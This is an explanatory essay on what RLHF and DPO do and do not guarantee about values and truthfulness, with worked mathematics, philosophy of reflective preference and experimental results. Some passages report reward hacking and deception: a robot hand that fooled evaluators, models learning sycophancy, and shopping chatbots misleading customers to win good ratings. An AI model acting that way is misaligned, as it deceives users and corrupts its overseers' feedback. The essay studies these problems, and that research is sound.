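# What Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Does Not Guarantee About Values and Truthfulness

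## How preference training works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, and a second network learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write the objective in code. There is no formula for a clear explanation or a decent poem, but most readers can say which of two attempts they prefer.

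In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace preference training to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers an actor's goals from behaviour. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games using human comparisons of clips of play, and by 2019 researchers had applied the idea to language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats the method used for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 as the standard three-stage recipe. Later that year, OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

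### From a pretrained model to a recorded choice

The process starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and plant breeders' rights. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through RLHF and other training after pretraining, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

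Developers begin to close that gap with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate, token by token, good answers to a set of prompts. In the InstructGPT period, about 10,000 examples were enough. The resulting model usually becomes the reference model, which is kept fixed so that developers can measure how far later training moves the model away from it.

Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator reads both and marks the better one. Some early interfaces also let the evaluator record how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with a firm preference for one answer at each end, but the developers still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it. Lambert also points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

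### How choices become scores

The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. To learn such numbers from wins and losses, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depend only on the difference in their scores:

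P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering the average of this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. In the second case, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. If evaluators pick B over A in 73% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when B's score is about 1 point higher than A's. The score gap therefore reflects how often people choose one answer over another.

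Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the formula's result, so the scores have no natural zero. They also have no natural unit. A fuller version of the model multiplies the gap between scores by a choice sharpness, κ (kappa), which measures how reliably a person picks the answer they value more. The standard formula fixes κ at 1 because comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish a careful evaluator with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

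### How scores change the model

The last stage trains the language model to earn high scores without moving far from the reference model. Writing π(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability, the objective is:

maximise: expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ref)

KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) over the answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a small β means strong optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing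 onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they merge into the average of r − β log(π / ref). A little rearrangement turns that into the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, multiplied by −β, plus a quantity that π cannot affect. KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when two distributions coincide, so the best π is that distribution:

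π(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then divided by the sum Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Evaluators choose B over A in 73% of comparisons, so the scores can be set to r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1. With β = 0.5, A keeps its weight of 0.8 and B's weight becomes 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48. Rescaling gives B its optimal probability, 65%. The expected reward is then 0.65 and the KL divergence is 0.47, so the objective is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41. The objective would be 0.20 if the model were left unchanged, and just under 0.20 if it always chose B, which would raise the reward to 1 but the KL divergence to 1.61.

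| β | Factor applied to B | Probability of B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

The evaluators' choices are the same in every row, but at β = 0.1 a preference of 73 to 27 means the model almost always gives the preferred answer. This matters a good deal if the 27% were people who wanted something different. At its optimum, preference training reweights what the reference model could already write, because it multiplies that model's probabilities and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

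Developers cannot compute Z(x) for real text because it is a sum over every possible answer. Instead, they sample answers from the model, subtract the penalty from each answer's score, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make the answers with higher results more likely. Early recipes usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training approximates the target given by the formula, with varying success.

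### Direct preference optimisation and best-of-N

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express the score in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The formula then predicts human choices from the language model's own probabilities, which the usual loss can train directly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express every set of Bradley-Terry scores up to a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the best model. With ideal data and perfect fitting, DPO and RLHF therefore produce the same model.

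*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as advantages of DPO, but with real data, its basic form is limited to learning from a fixed set of comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need comparisons that cover the answers of any model they might arrive at, while reinforcement learning, which generates new answers during training, needs comparisons that cover only the best model's answers. Lambert adds that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, the rejected one more, and that the freed probability may go to answers nobody rated. In the comparisons he reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He still recommends starting with DPO because the choice of data tends to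 matter more than the choice of algorithm.

In best-of-N, the model generates N answers to a prompt, and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. The model's weights don't change. In the two-answer example, B has a 20% chance on each draw, so the probability that it appears at least once is 59% in 4 draws and 97% in 16. Raising N therefore has much the same effect as lowering β. Researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline for RLHF because it shows how much a reward model can achieve by selection alone. A related method, rejection sampling, trains the model on the highest-scoring answers, typically chosen from 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

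### What the mathematics guarantees, and on what conditions

Suppose one person makes all the choices, and those choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed set of scores. Suppose also that there are enough comparisons, that they cover the answers that matter, that the reward model can fit them, and that the optimiser finds the true maximum. Then the learned scores match that person's scores, up to a constant for each prompt, and the trained model makes the best possible trade-off between those scores and closeness to the reference model.

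This guarantee is real, but it does not include truth or anyone's considered values, which affect training only through the evaluator. Rafailov and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They say a model should be aware of the misconception but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training achieves this if evaluators mark the misconception down, but if they share it, training that works perfectly makes the model assert it more often.

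The guarantee, and the conclusions people commonly draw from it, depend on a number of assumptions:

- A recorded choice reflects what the evaluator values, apart from random slips of the kind the logistic formula describes. This rules out systematic cycles. Raheja and Pochhi note that people do sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons.
- The choice a person makes while labelling is the one they would make after adequate information, time and thought, which is their reflective preference. Lambert observes that preferences drift, and may do so even while someone labels a long run of examples.
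- A single set of scores can stand for many people.
- Evaluators can tell which answer is better, including when it is better because it is true.
- The reward model stays accurate on the answers that the optimised model learns to write, which are not the answers the evaluators saw. Where it fails, further optimisation can make the model worse.
- Evaluators' mistakes scatter. A lean that many of them share, such as a liking for answers that agree with them, does not average out, and the reward model learns it as part of the preference.
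- A model that has learned to give approved answers has also changed in what it represents as true. The mathematics concerns only the probabilities of answers, so this is something people add to it.
- The trained behaviour goes deep enough to hold on prompts unlike the training prompts and under pressure to abandon it. The mathematics does not promise this either, because real training covers only a sample of prompts.

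### The 2023 survey

A 2023 survey by Casper and 31 co-authors organises many of these points, which critics had previously raised individually. It groups the problems by stage: getting good feedback from people, learning a good reward model, and optimising the language model. A further group covers the difficulties of learning a reward model and a language model together. The survey also separates tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could reasonably address, from fundamental ones, which require another method or additional safeguards.

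Casper and colleagues classify mistakes by tired or hurried evaluators as tractable, along with mistakes caused by missing information. As an example of missing information, they describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its evaluators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as though it was reaching for the object. They classify the fact that people can be misled as fundamental, because the reward model learns from approval and people sometimes approve of poor work. Casper and colleagues call the boundary between the two categories soft. This makes sense, since better camera angles would have helped evaluators judge the hand, but it is much harder to say what would help them judge a long legal argument or a large program.

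The survey belongs to the period of GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat, when RLHF was the main way to prepare a language model for release.

### Written principles and checkable rewards

Developers now combine human comparisons with other training signals. Lambert's account, current to September 2026, divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running code against tests. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI documented openly in 2024, used about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied more on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, using it at large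 scale on reasoning problems and then in a final stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models. More recently, developers have often trained several specialist models and then merged their skills into one.

Models increasingly make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and developers train it on the revised versions. A model then uses principles from the list to pick the better answer from each pair, and these choices replace human ones in RLHF. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. In a newer variant, the judging model gets a rubric for each prompt, with criteria such as whether a reply to a museum curator names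 exactly five artefacts from different cultures.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but more biased. This seems to understate the bias in human data, since he lists sycophancy and a preference for length among its faults. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what mix of human and AI comparisons they use to train their leading models, though Lambert judges that AI feedback has not fully replaced human feedback.

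These alternatives do not eliminate the assumptions. With AI feedback, the formulas stay the same and a judging model replaces the evaluator, so the guarantee applies to that model's scores. Lambert cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently and favoured their own answers. Checkable rewards remove the human choice wherever a reliable check exists. Medical advice, contested history and moral dilemmas usually have no such check, so the reward has to come from someone's judgement.

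Three questions therefore remain open for every form of preference training. Do the learned preferences match the values people hold on reflection? Does training change what a model represents as true, or only what it outputs? How much can researchers prove mathematically about the limits of optimising a preference that developers can only estimate?

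## Whether a choice between two answers reveals a person's values

Preference training learns from recorded choices, so it can learn a person's values only if those choices reveal them. Suppose a student submits an essay and asks whether the argument works. Answer A praises the argument, while Answer B correctly points out that the argument depends on a misread statistic. An evaluator picks A, and the reward model learns to score A above B.

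That record is of a momentary choice, made by one person in a minute or two with the information on the screen. If asked beforehand what makes good feedback, the evaluator might have said honesty, which would be a stated preference. After checking the statistic and thinking it over, they might well have chosen B, which would be their reflective preference. Their values are the things they care about that give them reasons to prefer one answer to another, such as honesty, kindness or the student's progress.

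Often all of these agree, but when they differ, reflection doesn't always favour the harsher answer. An evaluator who learns that the student is twelve and close to giving up might still choose A after a week's thought, because kindness matters more to them in this case. A developer who sees only that the evaluator chose A cannot tell this person from someone who chose it because they failed to check the statistic.

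### Why reflection might have authority

People regularly treat their own preferences as mistakes. A diner with a nut allergy who orders a soup and then learns that it contains nuts concludes that they were wrong to want it, not that their tastes have changed.

Several philosophers have developed this thought into ideal-adviser accounts of what is good for a person or what they have reason to do. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances, who would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton holds that clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest even while he wants milk. The adviser chooses for Lonnie as he actually is, so Lonnie-Plus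 might want Lonnie to hear a doctor's explanation that Lonnie-Plus himself doesn't need.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly argues that a person has reason to do what their fully rational self would want them to do in their actual situation. A fully rational self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has reasoned its desires into a coherent whole. Smith also makes the much more ambitious claim that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. On both accounts, the fully rational self's advice has authority because it starts from the person's own concerns and corrects only the kinds of error that they would recognise as errors.

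In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person examines their own judgements without imagining an adviser. They start with judgements they made calmly and confidently and look for principles that would explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, until the judgements and principles fit. An evaluator who wants honest criticism of their own essays but picks flattering feedback on other people's would have to find a principled difference between the cases or change their mind about one of them.

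In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a very powerful AI system, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example of volition, Fred decides on box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is therefore for box B.

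### Difficulties with idealised advice

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one adviser could judge all the lives a person might lead. He argues that the adviser must know what each life is like from the inside, and that descriptions are not enough. Living the lives one after another would not work either, because the experience of one changes the next. For example, someone who has already lived many other lives cannot find out what it is like to be an Amish person who has never known the alternatives. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would then have to recall them all at the end, and there may be no single point of view from which to compare them fairly.

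This is a serious problem when a model advises a user on whether to leave a religious community. It hardly matters for the essay, because an evaluator can compare the two answers by checking one statistic and learning a little about the student.

Reflection may also lead two people with the same starting views to different outlooks if they read the same books in a different order or talk first to different friends. Each could regard their own outlook as an improvement. Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium, and nobody has been able to test Smith's claim that they would converge. Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for cases where the extrapolation becomes unpredictable.

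Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish learning from changes of value. Learning the truth about the statistic gives a person a better-informed preference, but practising an art form until they love it, or adapting to an oppressive household, gives them a different preference that is no better informed than the old one. In the latter cases, information cannot determine whether an assistant should follow the old preference or the new one. A cautious developer could rely on reflection only where most reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer. That would probably cover the misread statistic, but not how bluntly an assistant should mention it.

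Someone also has to set the conditions for reflection, and in AI development the company does. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a set of preferences doesn't determine what counts as full information. An evaluator might get ten minutes or ten days, a friendly discussion partner or a hostile one, bare statistics or vivid stories. Each of these decisions can affect the result.

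### Choices as evidence of values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several things that an AI system could follow, including instructions, intentions and revealed preferences, which are the preferences people show through their behaviour. Revealed preferences have clear advantages because the data are available, economists have studied them for decades, and a system that has learned them can respond in real time without waiting for instructions.

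Gabriel nevertheless argues against treating people's preferences as the goal. Preferences give little guidance on situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies. People choose things that harm them, because they don't foresee the consequences, have an addiction, care too little about the future or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A system that gave them only what they had learned to ask for would help keep them deprived.

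Informed preferences avoid many mistakes of fact and reasoning. But Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that a well-informed person who reasons perfectly about how to get what they want can still want to harm themselves or others. Some philosophers reply that rationality also rules out worthless goals, such as spending a life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it allows. Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can let a system follow a person's directions within limits. He thinks the hard part is choosing those principles fairly when people's moral beliefs differ.

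Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are basic. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People construct preferences, sometimes on the spot, from values, social norms and other reasons. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' three-stage model, a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs the results against one another where they can, and then decides. In the essay case, A does well on kindness and B on honesty. The evaluator weighs the two for this student and clicks, and the developers record only the click. The same evaluator might weigh kindness and honesty quite differently for a surgeon's draft report, and a reward model trained on clicks about student essays has no data from which to predict this.

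People sometimes cannot weigh competing values well enough to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better without finding them equal. An interface that requires a choice will still record a preference, and a single score cannot represent the person's inability to compare the options.

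Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept RLHF as a method for limited tasks but reject the usual description of it as satisfying human preferences. Evaluators seldom report what they want for themselves. They judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, usually because the developers asked them to. Their choices are evidence about how those standards apply, and training should aim at the standards themselves. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be an ideal of good assistance that the people affected have agreed on. This account describes the evaluator's job more accurately, but developers still face the difficult tasks of getting agreement on the standard and noticing when evaluators misapply it.

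Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's choices as well as the choices themselves. If someone puts career before relationships, preference data look the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They also think written principles are too loose. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without listing the right ones. Such a model might require, for example, that a value be part of living well or improve on an earlier value by the standards of the person who holds it.

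Edelman and colleagues' main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants describe what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. The interviews are meant to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The restrictions on what counts as a value are also not entirely neutral. One version excludes "acquiring wealth" as a mere means to other ends, even for people who think it is part of a good life.

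Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more generally from Hume's claim that facts alone never entail what ought to be done. A comparison records the fact that someone picked A. They may have done so from deep moral commitment, on a whim, to conform, because they misunderstood, or to influence the model. Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioural data will resolve this. Developers could assume a moral theory and use the data only to fill in the details, but Spizzirri replies that this is itself a value judgement. They could also keep collecting new comparisons, which Spizzirri considers a step in the right direction, although newer facts still don't entail what ought to be done.

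The argument conflates a factual question, whether a choice was a whim, with a moral one, whether a model ought to follow the evaluator's settled commitments. Asking the evaluator again next week would usually help to answer the first question but won't answer the second. Anyone who draws moral conclusions from facts needs a moral premise, and people do find premises they can defend. Hume's point means that developers must state their premise openly, but it doesn't show that they cannot have a good one. Spizzirri also argues against fixed specifications on the grounds that values conflict and that concepts change in meaning as AI spreads, but accepts that such specifications are often adequate for limited, monitored tools.

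### The case for taking choices at face value

There is a good case for relying on evaluators' actual choices rather than on what they would choose if fully informed, because only the actual choices can be checked. Claims about what people would want on reflection are hard to refute, so a company could present its own tastes or commercial interests as the public's considered view.

Relying on people's choices also respects their judgement. Adults are entitled to enjoy a sentimental poem, or to ask for a gentle review of their novel, without having to show that they would still want it under ideal conditions. Correcting them for their own good is paternalistic, and the person correcting them may be mistaken.

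In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add a psychological argument against economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices. Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The diner need not have reasoned badly either time. The display may simply affect what they feel like eating, in which case there is no consistent preference underneath the choices to find.

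This defence works best for matters of taste that affect only the person choosing. But in RLHF, evaluators usually choose for other people. A novelist may ask for a gentle review, but that is no reason to count a stranger's preference that all novelists should get one. Also, not every correction overrides someone's choice. If the model tells the student that the statistic has been misread, the student can still ignore the correction, and is better placed to judge the essay. The charge of paternalism is stronger against a system that refuses a person's request because they would supposedly disapprove of it on reflection.

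### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot justify assuming that a person's choices show their values, or that the errors in those choices can be identified and corrected.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. The resulting behaviour is p(R). Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation could not work out R, because any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed actions.

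The negative of the true reward, −R, also fits the person's behaviour. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. Negating the reward reverses the ranking of answers, so this ambiguity is worse than the freedom to add a constant to every Bradley-Terry score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

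Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates p and R, and find that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. The reversed pair only adds minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some absurd pairs also come close to the minimum length. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts entirely by rote, and another describes a perfectly rational person who wants exactly whatever they do.

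A realistic description is probably longer because it has to include the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, and their results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. The finding that all of these descriptions fit the behaviour depends on neither the conjecture nor the assumption.

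They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has very good cards, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals both lead her to call.

The same thing can happen with evaluators. Suppose one evaluator sees 100 pairs like the one about the essay and picks the flattering answer in 73 of them. Let v be how much more they value the flattering answer than the accurate one (negative if they value it less). Let b be how much error pushes them toward the flattering answer, for instance because they mistake a pleasant, confident answer for a correct one. If the chance of picking the flattering answer is σ(v + b), where σ is the logistic function, the data imply that v + b is about 1,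 but not how much of that total is v and how much is b.

| Evaluator | v | b | Picks the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values flattery and chooses well | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Values both equally and errs | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Values truth and errs more | −1 | 2 | 73% |

Standard preference training sets b to zero and so assumes that the evaluator values flattery. If the evaluator values truth instead, the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Strong optimisation makes this much worse, because the trained model would then almost always give the answer that the evaluator values less.

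Testing the reward model on new choices would not expose the mistake, because all three descriptions predict those choices equally well. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, notes that when two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use to predict. The choice of description matters a lot here, though, because developers use the learned scores to decide how a model should behave.

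### Assumptions that would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Several such assumptions could distinguish between the evaluators in the table, though some have much better support than others.

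Standard training assumes that people's errors are random. This assumption is convenient and describes behaviour on various datasets better than perfect rationality does. But psychologists have documented many errors that lean in one direction, including overconfidence and the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices. In the flattery example, assuming random errors presupposes an answer to whether the choice reveals the person's values.

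Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory, which is called resource rationality. Errors should then shrink as those limits ease, so choices people make after longer thought are better evidence of what they value. Suppose the evaluator gets a fact-check and ten more minutes for each pair, and their rate of picking flattery falls from 73% to 27%. The total v + b has fallen from 1 to −1, and under this assumption the difference is due to error. Researchers have used resource rationality to explain several biases, including people's tendency to overweight extreme events.

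This is good support, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the assumption may avoid the ambiguity. A sceptic could reply that the evaluator still likes flattery and switched because the fact-check made the choice embarrassing. Experiments that prompt people to reflect can show that people switch answers, but showing why they switch requires some assumption of this kind.

Developers could also believe what people say about their own mistakes. If an evaluator says, "I missed the statistic, and B was better," developers would treat the choice of A as an error. This is the least paternalistic correction because it comes from the person concerned. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Evaluators can also easily say that they value truth, whether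 or not they do.

In the poker example, one could settle the matter by looking at how Alice decides. If she were a computer program, the code might show that she estimates her chances from the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

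The most practical assumption is that evaluators apply standards rather than report their wishes, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold. If the instructions ask for the more accurate answer, then picking a flattering falsehood is an error, even if the evaluator likes it better. This assumption requires no theory of the evaluator's mind. It is well supported where people agree on the standard and somebody can check the result, as with the misread statistic. It helps much less in deciding how blunt to be with a discouraged twelve-year-old, because people disagree about the standard itself.

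## What changes when people judge after reflection or after the outcome

In the essay example, an evaluator might change their mind after a fact-check and ten more minutes with the essay. Researchers have run similar experiments in which people judge again after talking through their reasons or seeing the outcome. When the two judgements differ, the person may have learned something, or their values may have changed.

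### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

People often rate advice before they have acted on it. They have to predict how things will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards a model for making people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects the rating after a simulated consequence. They tested it mainly on a chatbot for an online shop:

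1. A simulated customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the cheapest one that has it. The shop offers three options. The chatbot has a list of their features, which the customer cannot see.
2. The customer asks the chatbot about the options, then buys one or leaves.
3. A language model serving as a "world model" generates the consequence, for instance that the television does not have 8K resolution after all.
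4. A language model standing in for the evaluator compares the service at two shops in the light of what happened, and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons, using PPO or DPO.

The ordinary RLHF in their experiments leaves out step 3, so the evaluator has only the conversations to go on.

Liang and colleagues measure satisfaction separately from what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

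Ordinary RLHF with PPO gave Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys something that lacks the feature they needed, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States test two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8b and trained with DPO. Each person received a shopping requirement, used one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

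| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one led them into much worse purchases. This is good evidence that people can initially approve of a chatbot despite a failure they would mind. However, the purchases were imaginary, the study took about five minutes, and the researchers supplied the requirement. People changed their ratings because they learned a fact, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when they reconsider what they want.

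### What depends on the simulation

In the shop, the world model only has to compare a purchase with a list of features, but no such list exists for advice about a career or a medical treatment. Liang and colleagues reply that the world model need not be perfect. If it never sees the chatbot's side of the conversation, the chatbot's claims cannot make its forecast more optimistic. When they used Llama-2-7b itself as the world model instead of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

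This deals with errors the chatbot could cause, but other errors can still affect training. If a world model wrongly predicts that a diet cures headaches, advice to follow it will keep earning good ratings, and the chatbot will learn to give that advice.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose each further step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, and the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the part they don't see can change the difference in value between two answers by at most:

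γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees true consequences and that the person's preferences stay the same.

The results also depend on how closely the simulated evaluators resemble people. In a separate check on ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the language model's shop preference matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This test is limited because it covered only ten scenarios, all with a clear requirement.

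Hindsight about one purchase also leaves out the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher worked as promised, so a customer who learned only about their own purchase had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the evaluator learns about every option, but in real life people rarely find out how the options they rejected would have turned out.

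### Reflecting in conversation

Knowing the outcome is of limited use when the question is what someone means by a word such as "respectful". *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes two experiments in which a language model helped people work out their own answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents the same experiments with the same 30 participants, so it adds no independent evidence.

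In the first experiment, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a small grid, where it and three others each owned an orchard. Participants explained whether the character was behaving respectfully in a few varied examples. The language model then guessed which features mattered to each participant and suggested others. For example, someone who had mentioned only staying in one's own orchard might have to consider whether picking up a neighbour's litter is respectful. After replying, participants could explain the examples again. They then explained a case that was hard for the model to classify. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

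Each participant then labelled 50 more examples. A language model given the whole conversation predicted the person's labels on 20 of them with 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The baseline, a similar model without the reflective part of the conversation, scored 59%. The difference was 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 13.

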